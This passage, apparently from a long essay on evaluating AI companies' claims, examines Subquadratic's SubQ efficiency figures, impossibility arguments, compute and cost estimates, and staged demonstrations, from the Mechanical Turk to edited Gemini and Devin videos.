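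Alman and Yu's theorem applies to SubQ, as it does to every linear-time system. If SETH is true, there are long lists of documents in which SubQ cannot find the most similar pair in one pass. A tester could look for this weakness with 100,000 short, random-looking records, two of which nearly match. The match must not be exact, because sorting a list finds exact duplicates quickly. The tester should also run the test on a model with standard attention. Alman and Yu prove that such a model can find the pair with suitable weights, but ordinary training may not produce those weights.

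### What outsiders found

Researchers and engineers were divided. The commentator Dan McAteer wrote that SubQ was "either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer… or it's AI Theranos", according to VentureBeat's *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* (2026). The transformer is the attention-based design behind most language models, and Theranos was a blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that SubQ was an existing Chinese model with sparse attention added. Alex Whedon, then Subquadratic's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company had started from open-source weights, citing its limited funding.

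Depue also complained that the claims of linear growth and the reported speeds "don't seem to line up", and critics had good reason to be confused, because the company's own figures were inconsistent. Its technical post gives the speed-up at one million tokens as 56.2 times in one table and 52.2 in another. If standard attention is quadratic and SubQ is linear, the speed-up should double each time the text doubles. The first table fits this well (6.9, 13.5, 27.5 and 56.2), but the second is much less regular (7.2, 13.2, 23.0 and 52.2). Dangel's launch post says that SubQ needs "63% less compute", but the technical post of the same day says 62.8 times less. A 63% cut would reduce compute by a factor of less than three. These look like careless mistakes, but an outsider could not rule out something worse from the numbers alone.

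Better evidence came from Appen, a company that evaluates AI models, although Subquadratic had hired it, which raises the usual concern about testers paid by the company they test. Appen's report, *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026), compares the speed of SubQ's attention with that of FlashAttention-2, a widely used program that computes standard attention efficiently without changing its results. At one million tokens, SubQ's method took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, about 56 times as long.

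How these times grow with text length is more informative than the headline speed-up. When the text became eight times longer, FlashAttention-2 took 66.55 times as long, close to the 64 expected of a quadratic method, while SubQ's attention took 7.95 times as long. If a hidden quadratic step had accounted for even 5% of SubQ's attention time at one million tokens, it would have taken about 8.4 times as long. The test is therefore strong evidence that the attention code Appen timed is close to linear over that range.

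Appen's test is weaker evidence about the whole product, because speeding up attention does not speed up the rest of a language model. If attention takes 90% of the time, making it 56 times faster speeds up the whole model by only about 8.6 times. Appen also had access only to the company's programming interface, not to the model weights. It could time the system and mark its answers, but it could not inspect how the system chose pairs or confirm that the code it timed also produced the answers.

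SubQ's accuracy results were good but uneven. In Appen's tests, it scored 95.6% at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in long texts. It found single planted facts every time, but finding one distinctive fact is about the easiest task for a sparse method, because a good selector needs to find only one strong match. On tasks with two, four and eight competing keys, SubQ scored 96%, 83% and 68%, a decline that Appen regards as normal for all designs.

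That matters for the most striking result in the June report, 98% accuracy at 12 million tokens. The model had to retrieve one planted code per question, and it answered 49 of 50 questions correctly. With that score, a true success rate much below 90% is unlikely. Ramirez and colleagues report the results at 6 and 12 million tokens as results for SubQ-1.1-Small itself, but Appen's summary of the same tests, *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026), attributes them to a "nano variant".

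According to the June report, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), the company replaced the standard attention in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It then extended the model's limit in stages from 262,000 tokens to 2 million, training it on roughly a trillion more tokens. Starting from an existing model is a sensible way to save money, but it changes what some of the scores mean. SubQ's 85.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions probably depends heavily on knowledge the original model already had. Comparing SubQ with that model on the same tests would show how the new attention affected quality, but Ramirez and colleagues do not name the original and compare SubQ only with other companies' models.

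The table separates what Appen measured from what only the company has reported.

| Result | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of attention at 1 million tokens | 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2 | Appen, May |
| Arithmetic in attention at 1 million tokens | 62.8 times less | Appen, May |
| Finding eight facts in up to 1 million tokens | 86.2% | Appen, May |
| Programming problems, four attempts each | 89.7% | Appen, June |
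| Finding one fact in 12 million tokens | 49 of 50 | Appen, June, for a "nano variant" |
| Share of pairs used at 12 million tokens | 0.13% | The company |
| Arithmetic in attention at 12 million tokens | almost 1,000 times less | The company |
| Cost of one long-text test | $8, against about $2,600 for Anthropic's top model | The company |

In June, Depue told The Next Web (*A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*) that Subquadratic might well have built something useful, but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the quadratic bottleneck. This was a fair reading, because the tests supported the claim that the attention method was fast and found planted facts well, but did not establish that it could replace standard attention in general. Only a handful of customers could try it then.

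That changed on 2 December 2026, when the company released a model called SubQ Savant to the public. It accepts 4 million tokens, a third of the length claimed in May. Whedon, by then chief executive, told Dotson that customers needed time to get used to such long inputs (*Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, 2026). In May the company had aimed for 50 million tokens by the end of the year.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the model scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens and does 575 times less arithmetic per attention layer than a standard design. This time the company's count includes the arithmetic needed for selection. On programming and science tests, Savant scores a little below Anthropic's mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5. The company produced all of these figures itself, but outsiders can now check many of them.

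The company says that Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin its answer when given 1 million tokens and 45 seconds when given 4 million. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the text. If quadratic attention dominated the work, the second figure would be closer to 160 seconds. Anyone with an account can repeat the measurement, but a company could disguise quadratic growth by giving long requests more chips.

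### Similar claims by others

Earlier announcements gave people good reason to doubt SubQ. The essay *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* discusses several designs whose supporters said they escaped quadratic growth, including Mamba, Kimi Linear and DeepSeek's sparse attention. VentureBeat quotes its conclusion that in practice such methods "only improve attention by a constant factor". Such an improvement can save a lot of money, but it doesn't make very long texts affordable.

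The nearest precedent is the American start-up Magic. In August 2024 it announced a model that could handle 100 million tokens, claimed an efficiency advantage of about 1,000 times, and raised roughly $500 million on the strength of such claims. By early 2026, VentureBeat had found no public evidence that anyone outside the company was using the model. This is evidence against the claim, though not proof, because a working model that efficient would be easy to sell. Subquadratic looked much like Magic in May, but it has since had outside tests and a public release.

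Openly published research has also made SubQ's claim less surprising. In October 2026 the AI company Zyphra published *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026), which describes a method that arranges the text as a tree. The lowest level holds the tokens' keys, and each level above holds compressed summaries of the level below. A query starts at the top and goes down only the most promising branches.

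For example, if each summary covers 64 items on the level below, four levels are enough for 16.8 million tokens. A query that scores the 64 summaries at the top and then follows the best 32 branches at each step makes about 6,200 comparisons instead of millions. The risk is that a summary may give no hint of a detail below it. The hard inputs in the theorems are hard for this sort of reason, because only looking at the pair itself reveals that it matters.

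Millidge fitted the method to existing models with only a billion tokens of extra training, and reports that the models kept their performance on long-text retrieval, mathematics and programming. He says the computation grows faster than linearly but slower than quadratically with text length, a more modest claim than Subquadratic's. Whittington (2026), in *Latent Sparse Attention*, groups keys into nested clusters for a similar purpose. At 10 million tokens, one attention layer of an existing model read its input 72 times faster with this method than with full attention. If SubQ's 56-fold advantage at 1 million tokens kept growing in proportion to text length, it would be about 560-fold at 10 million. These results show that a model can select the right tokens with little computation, but SubQ's claim still goes well beyond what others have published.

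### Hard problems with easy cases

Protein folding shows that applying a worst-case bound to natural data can lead to badly wrong conclusions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In a much simplified model, each link in the chain either repels water or does not, the chain lies on a three-dimensional grid, and the best fold brings the most water-repelling links together. *Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-Hydrophilic (HP) Model is NP-Complete* (Berger and Leighton, 1998) proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. It would be a mistake to conclude that the shapes of real proteins cannot be predicted, because the proof concerns the worst case and natural proteins need not be worst cases.

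Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 system predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a blind international contest with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error of about one ångström in the position of a protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold's success is consistent with Berger and Leighton's theorem, which covers every possible chain, including ones that no organism makes. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, because a misfolded protein is usually useless or harmful. Related proteins in other species also contain clues about which parts of a protein touch. AlphaFold learned from these regularities and is less accurate where they are missing, as in proteins with few known relatives. It also gives an approximate answer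 without proving that no better fold exists.

By the same reasoning, the attention theorems do not rule out SubQ, but that does not show that SubQ works. Only tests can show whether natural text has enough structure for a selector that uses little compute to find nearly everything that matters.

### Arguments that AI itself must fail

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses complexity theory against the much broader claim that people can feasibly create human-like intelligence by training on data. The paper imagines an engineer who has unlimited access to accurate examples of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method. The engineer must produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might noticeably more often than chance. The paper gives a proof that no efficient method can always achieve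 this, unless efficient randomised methods can solve every problem in NP. It concludes that, despite what companies say, human-level AI will not arrive in the foreseeable future.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples of human behaviour could follow any pattern, including patterns contrived to be unlearnable. Human behaviour follows one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that this pattern is hard to learn. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the kinds of pattern that real learning systems learn easily.

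This objection seems to defeat the proof. The mathematics uses no facts about people, so substituting the labels on handwritten digits would give the same conclusion, yet machines learned to read handwritten digits decades ago. Van Rooij and colleagues could still say that nobody has proved human behaviour to be learnable. That would be true, but it would not settle the question, as they set out to do.

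Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a narrower argument in *Hallucination Stations*. For an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, a standard language model does on the order of *N*² × *d* operations to produce its next token. The time hierarchy theorem, which does not rely on any unproved conjecture, implies that for any such limit, some problems take more steps. Sikka and Sikka conclude that language models cannot reliably carry out tasks above a certain complexity, such as multiplying large matrices by the usual method, or check that such tasks were done correctly. To confirm that a travelling salesman's route is the shortest possible, for instance, a model might have to rule out a vast number of other routes.

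The argument is sound for a single token. But a model that reasons in writing produces thousands of tokens and does a new round of computation for each. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), proved that a suitable transformer can solve any polynomial-time problem if it can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps. Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply, answering that each step still has the same limit and that real systems get far fewer steps than many tasks need.

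Tools weaken that answer. Multiplying two matrices with a thousand rows and columns takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method, too many for a model to sensibly write out. But the model can write one line of code that an ordinary computer runs in a fraction of a second. Computers can also check a model's answers, as they did when GPT-6 Astra wrote its solutions to Erdős's conjectures in a verifiable form. Some tasks need more steps than any computer could perform, but these are no easier for people or conventional software. Sikka and Sikka's proof about a language model answering in one step therefore does not carry over to a system that contains the model.

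### Questions to put to an impossibility argument

Someone who hears that a claim about AI is mathematically impossible can ask:

- **Does the company claim what the theorem forbids?** It helps to write the two statements side by side. "Linear time on every input, with the same output as standard attention" conflicts with SETH. "Linear time, with similar test scores" does not.
- **What does the proof assume?** A counting argument like the one against Jan Sloot assumes almost nothing. An argument from SETH can be no more certain than SETH.
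- **Does the bound cover every input or typical ones?** If it covers only the worst inputs, the critic still has to show that they turn up in practice. The company, for its part, should say where its method fails.
- **How much error does the bound allow?** A proof about exact answers may not apply to approximate ones, and a proof about percentage errors may not apply to small fixed errors.
- **At what size does the bound start to matter?** Many proofs cover only "large enough" inputs, without saying how large that is.
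- **Does the real system have resources that the proof leaves out?** It may be able to take more steps, run other software or draw on stored data.
- **Would the same argument rule out something that already exists?** If it would also show that machines cannot read handwriting or that proteins cannot fold, at least one of its premises does not fit the real world.

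## Estimates of computing power, cost and speed

A claim that contradicts no theorem may still require more computing power, money or time than the company making it could plausibly have. Outsiders can often check this by multiplying a few published figures. These estimates are reliable when they are based on the speed of a known chip, but much less certain when they are based on guesses about how a company trained its model.

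### How fast a chip can generate text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, a standard model uses all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights of a large model don't fit in the small, fast memory next to a chip's processing units, so the chip has to read them from its main memory again for every token. Each token therefore takes at least as long as one full reading of the weights, which gives a speed limit:

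tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Bandwidth is the rate at which memory delivers data. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, so the limit is 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens a second.

Arithmetic limits speed much less. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and an H100 can do nearly a quadrillion a second, enough for about 7,000 tokens. The chip can therefore serve many people at once, applying each batch of weights to all their requests before reading the next. A company can truthfully report thousands of tokens a second from one chip even though no single user gets more than 48.

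Several techniques loosen the limit for a single user:

- **More chips.** Eight H100s that share the weights have eight times the bandwidth, which raises the limit to about 380. Real speeds are lower because the chips spend time exchanging results.
- **Smaller weights.** Storing each weight in half a byte doubles the limit to 96, usually with some loss of quality.
- **Sparse models.** These use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, so it has far less to read than its size suggests.
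- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights. If each check yields three tokens on average, the limit rises to about 144, less the time spent drafting.

Some manufacturers, such as Cerebras, build chips that hold the weights next to the processing units and have thousands of times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

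Suppose a start-up says that its 70-gigabyte model writes 400 tokens a second for one user on one H100, and that it uses none of these techniques. At that speed, the chip can read only about 8 gigabytes per token, so at least one of those statements is false. The model may be much smaller than the company says. The company could also be using extra chips behind its programming interface, where a customer can't see them. Running the model on the tester's own hardware would rule out hidden chips.

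### Signs of human labour

Timing can also help show whether people are doing the work. Someone who types 80 words a minute needs more than six minutes to write 500 words, so a person could not have typed a 500-word answer to a new question within ten seconds. Slow answers are harder to interpret because software can be slow too, but their pattern over a week can help distinguish people from software.

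Suppose a company says its software reads 12,000 insurance forms every working day without human help. A customer finds that forms sent on a weekday morning come back in about five minutes, those sent at six in the evening come back after nine the next morning, and those sent on Saturday come back on Monday. Batch processing to save money would be more likely to happen at night, when computing is often cheaper. If staff were checking only the unclear forms, the clear ones should still come back at night. If the service also stops on public holidays in the country where the company has its support office, hidden workers are by far the most likely explanation.

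The volume of work gives an estimate of how many people it would take. If a person needs three minutes per form, 12,000 forms a day take 600 hours, or about 86 people each doing seven hours of productive work. Paid $5 an hour for an eight-hour day, they would cost about $3,400 a day, or 29 cents a form. If a language model uses 4,000 tokens per form at $1 per million tokens, it costs 0.4 cents a form, or $48 a day.

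| Monthly cost (21 working days) | Mostly people | Mostly software, with people checking one form in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | about $72,000 | about $7,000 |
| Computing | close to zero | about $1,000 |

An investor with access to the accounts can compare them with these figures. Wages of $7,000 would be consistent with the company automating 90% of the work, but not with its claim to use no human help. Wages of $72,000 would suggest that people handle nearly every form.

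A company can disguise these signs by hiring night shifts, delaying its software's answers at random or having another firm pay the workers. A sudden large order is harder to prepare for. If a customer sends 10,000 extra forms, software can usually clear them by renting more servers for an hour, but 86 people would need most of another day. Hidden workers may still be hard to detect from outside when customers expect a short wait, as with the shopping app Nate, which US prosecutors say secretly used people to complete purchases.

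### Estimating training compute

Claims about training are harder to check because outsiders see only the finished model. There are two common ways to estimate how many operations the training took. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust its weights. For a sparse model, the estimate includes only the parameters used for each token.

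The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. For example, 30,000 H100s running for four months at 40% of peak speed do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Leading companies rarely publish these inputs, so estimators infer them from prices, speeds and chip purchases. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave them a chance to check their results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used under 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The models included some that advanced the frontier, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic had made a similar correction in 2025, when it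 told a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduces.

After Kaplan's statement, the outside estimator Vladimir Nesov revised his figures in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which fits a model with 650 billion active parameters trained on 120 tokens per parameter. His new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which works out to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither input changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of about four. The parameter count is squared in this calculation because a larger model is also trained on more text.

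Nesov also notes that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement therefore can't settle an argument about any particular model.

The cost of a training run is also a poor guide to what a company spends. At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That money also pays for serving customers and for the many experiments that companies run before they commit to a large training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You says companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods.

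### How fast efficiency improves

Even an accurate estimate goes out of date quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. They first used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

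capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training method. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

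The figure is very uncertain. The yearly gain was fourfold and fivefold for two of the Llama families and twentyfold for the third. The full range was from no gain to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) earlier put the gain at about threefold a year. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, which fits the higher estimates better, but he doesn't give a yearly rate.

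The price of using a model has also fallen, but by how much depends heavily on the measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) put the fall at a factor of 13 a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a case in which the cost of scoring about 75% on a set of hard science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

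Buyers may save much less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that prices per token, adjusted for quality, only about halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate many more tokens as they reason. A company's claim to be "ten times cheaper" could therefore be true of its price per token even if its customers' bills don't fall tenfold.

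### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 DeepSeek became famous for a model that seemed to rival the best American ones, and many commentators said it had cost less than $6 million. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors feared AI would need far fewer chips.

The figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which the company had published the month before. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report stated that the figure covered only the official training of the model and left out earlier research and experiments.

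An outsider could check whether the hours were plausible. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The main stage of training used 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, and a smaller share of its peak at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. A claim of 200,000 hours would have been false, because each chip would have had to run at more than twice its 8-bit peak.

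This check shows that the figures are consistent, but false figures could also be made consistent. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters, because DeepSeek released the weights, but the only evidence for the number of tokens and the chip-hours is the company's own statement.

Most critics objected to what the figure left out. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that people were comparing one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek's model was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs.

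In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in a *Nature* paper that turning V3 into R1, the reasoning model that had caused the stir, had taken another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price. The company acknowledged using older Nvidia A100 chips for preparatory experiments. It also said that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. If so, V3 benefited from work that OpenAI had paid for.

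None of this contradicts the original figure. OpenAI's chief executive had said that GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, cost more than $100 million to train, at least 18 times V3's $5.6 million. Efficiency would improve 23-fold in 21 months if it improved sixfold a year. The comparison is rough because it compares a trend in computation with costs in dollars, but it suggests that $5.6 million was unsurprising for a single training run. It was a mistake to treat that figure as the cost of building a company like DeepSeek.

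### How large a mismatch should count

The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for other claims. One can start with the best estimate of what a comparable system cost, then allow for a sixfold improvement for each year since and a further factor of four for errors like the one Nesov corrected.

| Age of the system used for comparison | Improvement expected | Mismatch to allow, including estimating error |
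|---|---|---|
| New | none | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 10 times |
| 1 year | 6 times | 24 times |
| 2 years | 36 times | 144 times |

A mismatch within the allowance in the last column is hardly evidence against a claim. If the mismatch is up to ten times the allowance, the company should have to explain the saving and let somebody test it. Beyond that, an error or a misleading comparison is usually more likely than a real breakthrough, but the claim could still be true. Subquadratic claimed to run one long-text test about 325 times more cheaply than a rival's current model. That was far beyond the allowance for a new system, so the claim needed outside tests such as Appen's.

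The allowance applies only when both figures cover the same thing, such as two final training runs or two completed tasks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a new method's advantage can change greatly with the size of the training run, so a saving measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

Limits set by hardware need no such allowance. Better algorithms can reduce the number of bytes a chip has to read, but they can't make its memory deliver them faster. If a company has said which chip it uses, how many bytes are read per pass and how many tokens each pass produces, a speed of even twice the limit shows that something in its account is wrong.

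## Staged demonstrations

The owners of the Mechanical Turk, a chess "automaton" with a human player hidden in it, fooled audiences on and off for 84 years by inviting people to look inside. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian inventor, first showed it at the Austrian court in 1770. A life-sized figure in Ottoman dress sat behind a large wooden cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game, the showman opened the cabinet's doors, held a candle behind them so that light shone through, locked the cabinet and asked for a challenger.

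Edgar Allan Poe watched a later owner, Johann Maelzel, exhibit the machine in Richmond, Virginia, and described the routine in an 1836 essay reprinted in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*. Maelzel always opened the doors in the same order, starting with a cupboard full of machinery. He held a candle at its back door, then locked that door before opening the large compartment beside it. Without the candle, nobody could see more than about two inches into the first cupboard, but the audience thought it was seeing the whole interior at once.

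The clockwork reached only a third of the way back. The player sat on a sliding seat and moved to whichever part was out of sight, while dummy machinery slid into place to cover the gap. During the game he worked by candlelight, using magnets under the board to follow the pieces and levers to move the figure's arm.

Poe was right that Maelzel was hiding a person, but wrongly thought that the player climbed up into the figure and watched through gauze in its chest. Some of his reasoning was also bad. His essay, first printed in the Southern Literary Messenger, argued that the Turk could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost. Poe thought a pure machine "would always win", because a principle that could win one game could be extended to win them all. Library of America (2018) calls this overconfidence in logic-based machines. Chess programs lost to people for decades before they began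 to beat champions, so the Turk's losses were no evidence of a hidden player.

Poe also described a cleverer test. The figure's shoulder twitched about two seconds before its arm moved. Maelzel copied the opponent's moves onto the figure's board, but if the opponent took back a move in that gap, the arm stayed still even though Maelzel hadn't touched anything. Poe concluded that somebody was watching the opponent. This is hard to reconcile with the real mechanism, since a player under the board couldn't see the opponent's table, and Poe may have been mistaken about what happened. Still, it is a good idea to test a supposed machine by making a change that a person would notice and the machine could not.

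The best evidence of a hidden operator came from more ordinary observations. Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger, was never in sight during a performance, and when he fell ill in Richmond the performances stopped. In 1827 two boys on a Baltimore rooftop saw Schlumberger climb out of the cabinet on a hot day, and a local newspaper printed the story. A more prestigious paper suggested that Maelzel had planted the story as publicity, and his business hardly suffered.

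### Hidden people and machines

An operator is easier to hide outside the machine than inside it. In the late 1970s Quasar Industries, a New Jersey company, advertised a $4,000 household robot that could supposedly mop floors, mix cocktails and hold a conversation. According to *2027——人形机器人“电影宣发”大撞车之年*, an essay on how robot makers promote their products (斯马克开源, 2026), people kept asking Carnegie Mellon University's artificial intelligence laboratory why Quasar's speech recognition was so much better than its own. Four people from the laboratory went to see the robot in a Pittsburgh department store. They found a man in a blue suit about ten feet away from it, holding a hand to his mouth and speaking whenever the robot did.

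Wireless links now let a robot's operator sit in another building. On 10 October 2024 Tesla showed its humanoid robot, Optimus, at an event in Burbank, California, where the robots served drinks, played games and chatted with guests. Software handled the walking, but people remotely guided much of the rest, and Tesla had not announced this to the audience. Guests noticed that the robots spoke in different, very natural voices. In one guest's video, a robot's voice admits that a human is assisting it. Within days an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley told clients that the robots relied on remote operators. Because people guided so much of what the robots did, the event was almost no evidence that they could decide what to do, though it was decent evidence that they had good hands and balance.

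To catch an operator in the room, a tester can adapt Poe's idea by holding up a sign behind the robot's back and seeing whether the robot responds to it. This won't catch someone who sees only through the robot's cameras, but switching off the wireless link will, if the company says the robot runs on its own computer. If the robot needs a distant server, the tester can ask to see thirty robots working at once, which would take about thirty hidden operators, or check response times and working hours for signs of hidden staff.

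The hidden worker can also be another machine. Theranos, the blood-testing company, showed visitors its own device and then tested their blood elsewhere, and a software company can pass its users' questions to a rival's model. Examining the output closely doesn't reveal the substitution, because the output is real. The tester has to follow the sample, or run the software on a computer the company doesn't control.

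Remote control remains common. People with handheld controllers steered almost all the humanoid robots that boxed and danced at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair, in September 2026, according to Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026). *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), published by the small website Token Runner, checked ten videos from six robot makers. Only three, all from the company Figure, had a label stating that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and the site could not check the tenth. A label is only the company's word, but it is a specific claim that somebody can later prove false.

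### One good take out of many

A company making a video can keep filming until the system works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that succeeds 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. A flawless system would certainly produce a good take, so a single good take favors the flawless system by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. A system that works one time in a hundred has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, which would take ten hours to film at two minutes per try.

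The tester and the company can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on the number of runs and on what counts as a success, and then counting every run.

| Success rate on each try | At least one good take in 20 | 8 or more successes in 10 counted runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 20% | 99% | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 93% |

Eight or more successes in ten counted runs are about 12,000 times as likely from a system that succeeds 90% of the time as from one that succeeds 20% of the time. Ten runs take little effort for most software and are quite feasible for most robots, so a company that will show only one should have to explain why.

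The runs must also vary in the way that real use does. A robot that folds the same shirt on the same table ten times shows only that it can repeat one movement. In TechNews 科技新報's *人型機器人影片爆紅背後的迷思* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, warns that clips of dancing robots make people imagine abilities that the robots lack, and that the clips do not show stable, repeatable work in real settings.

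### Edited time and edited prompts

On 6 December 2023 Google released a video to promote Gemini, its new family of AI models. In it, a person draws, plays games and does tricks in front of a camera while talking to Gemini, which seems to watch and reply aloud immediately. In fact, Google's staff had given the model still images from the footage with typed prompts, and added the voices later. In a note under the video, Google acknowledged that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the model had never watched the video or heard the speaker.

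This came out within a day or so. Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how it had made the video, and its developer blog gave some of the actual prompts. In the video, the person silently makes three hand gestures, and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors. In the blog's version, the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a question that included the hint that it was a game. That task is much easier because the model doesn't have to follow movement, remember what it saw a few seconds ago, or work out by itself that the gestures belong together.

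Google said that the answers were real, and there is no good reason to doubt it. The video was misleading about the questions and the speed, which were what made it impressive. Viewers could have discovered this from the full prompts and an uncut recording with a clock in view. In May 2024, Google showed a prototype assistant that did converse about live video, and said it had filmed the demonstration in real time, in two continuous takes.

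Editing can also make slow work look fast. In March 2024 the American start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin completing a job from Upwork, a freelancing website, and in the text beneath it Cognition promised that viewers could watch Devin earn money from such work. In April Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video frame by frame and then did the job himself.

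Brown found that the customer had asked for instructions for running an existing program on a rented Amazon server. Cognition left that request out of its prompt, and Devin didn't supply the instructions. In the video Devin appears to find and repair faults in the customer's code, but Devin had written the faulty files itself. Brown worked out from the times visible on screen that Devin had taken more than six hours, whereas he needed about 36 minutes.

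Brown agreed that Devin was impressive software but objected to what Cognition had said about it. The company had also published a benchmark result in which Devin fixed about 14% of real software faults. This was far more than earlier systems had fixed, but much less than anyone who took the video as typical would have expected.

Brown's method works whenever a company leaves enough detail on the screen. Cognition's demonstration showed the original request, the files and the clock, so he could check them without the company's help. Few journalists could have done this themselves, but most could have asked an engineer to do it.

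### Prepared surroundings

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving through streets and parking itself. The video opened with a caption about the person in the driver's seat: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself."

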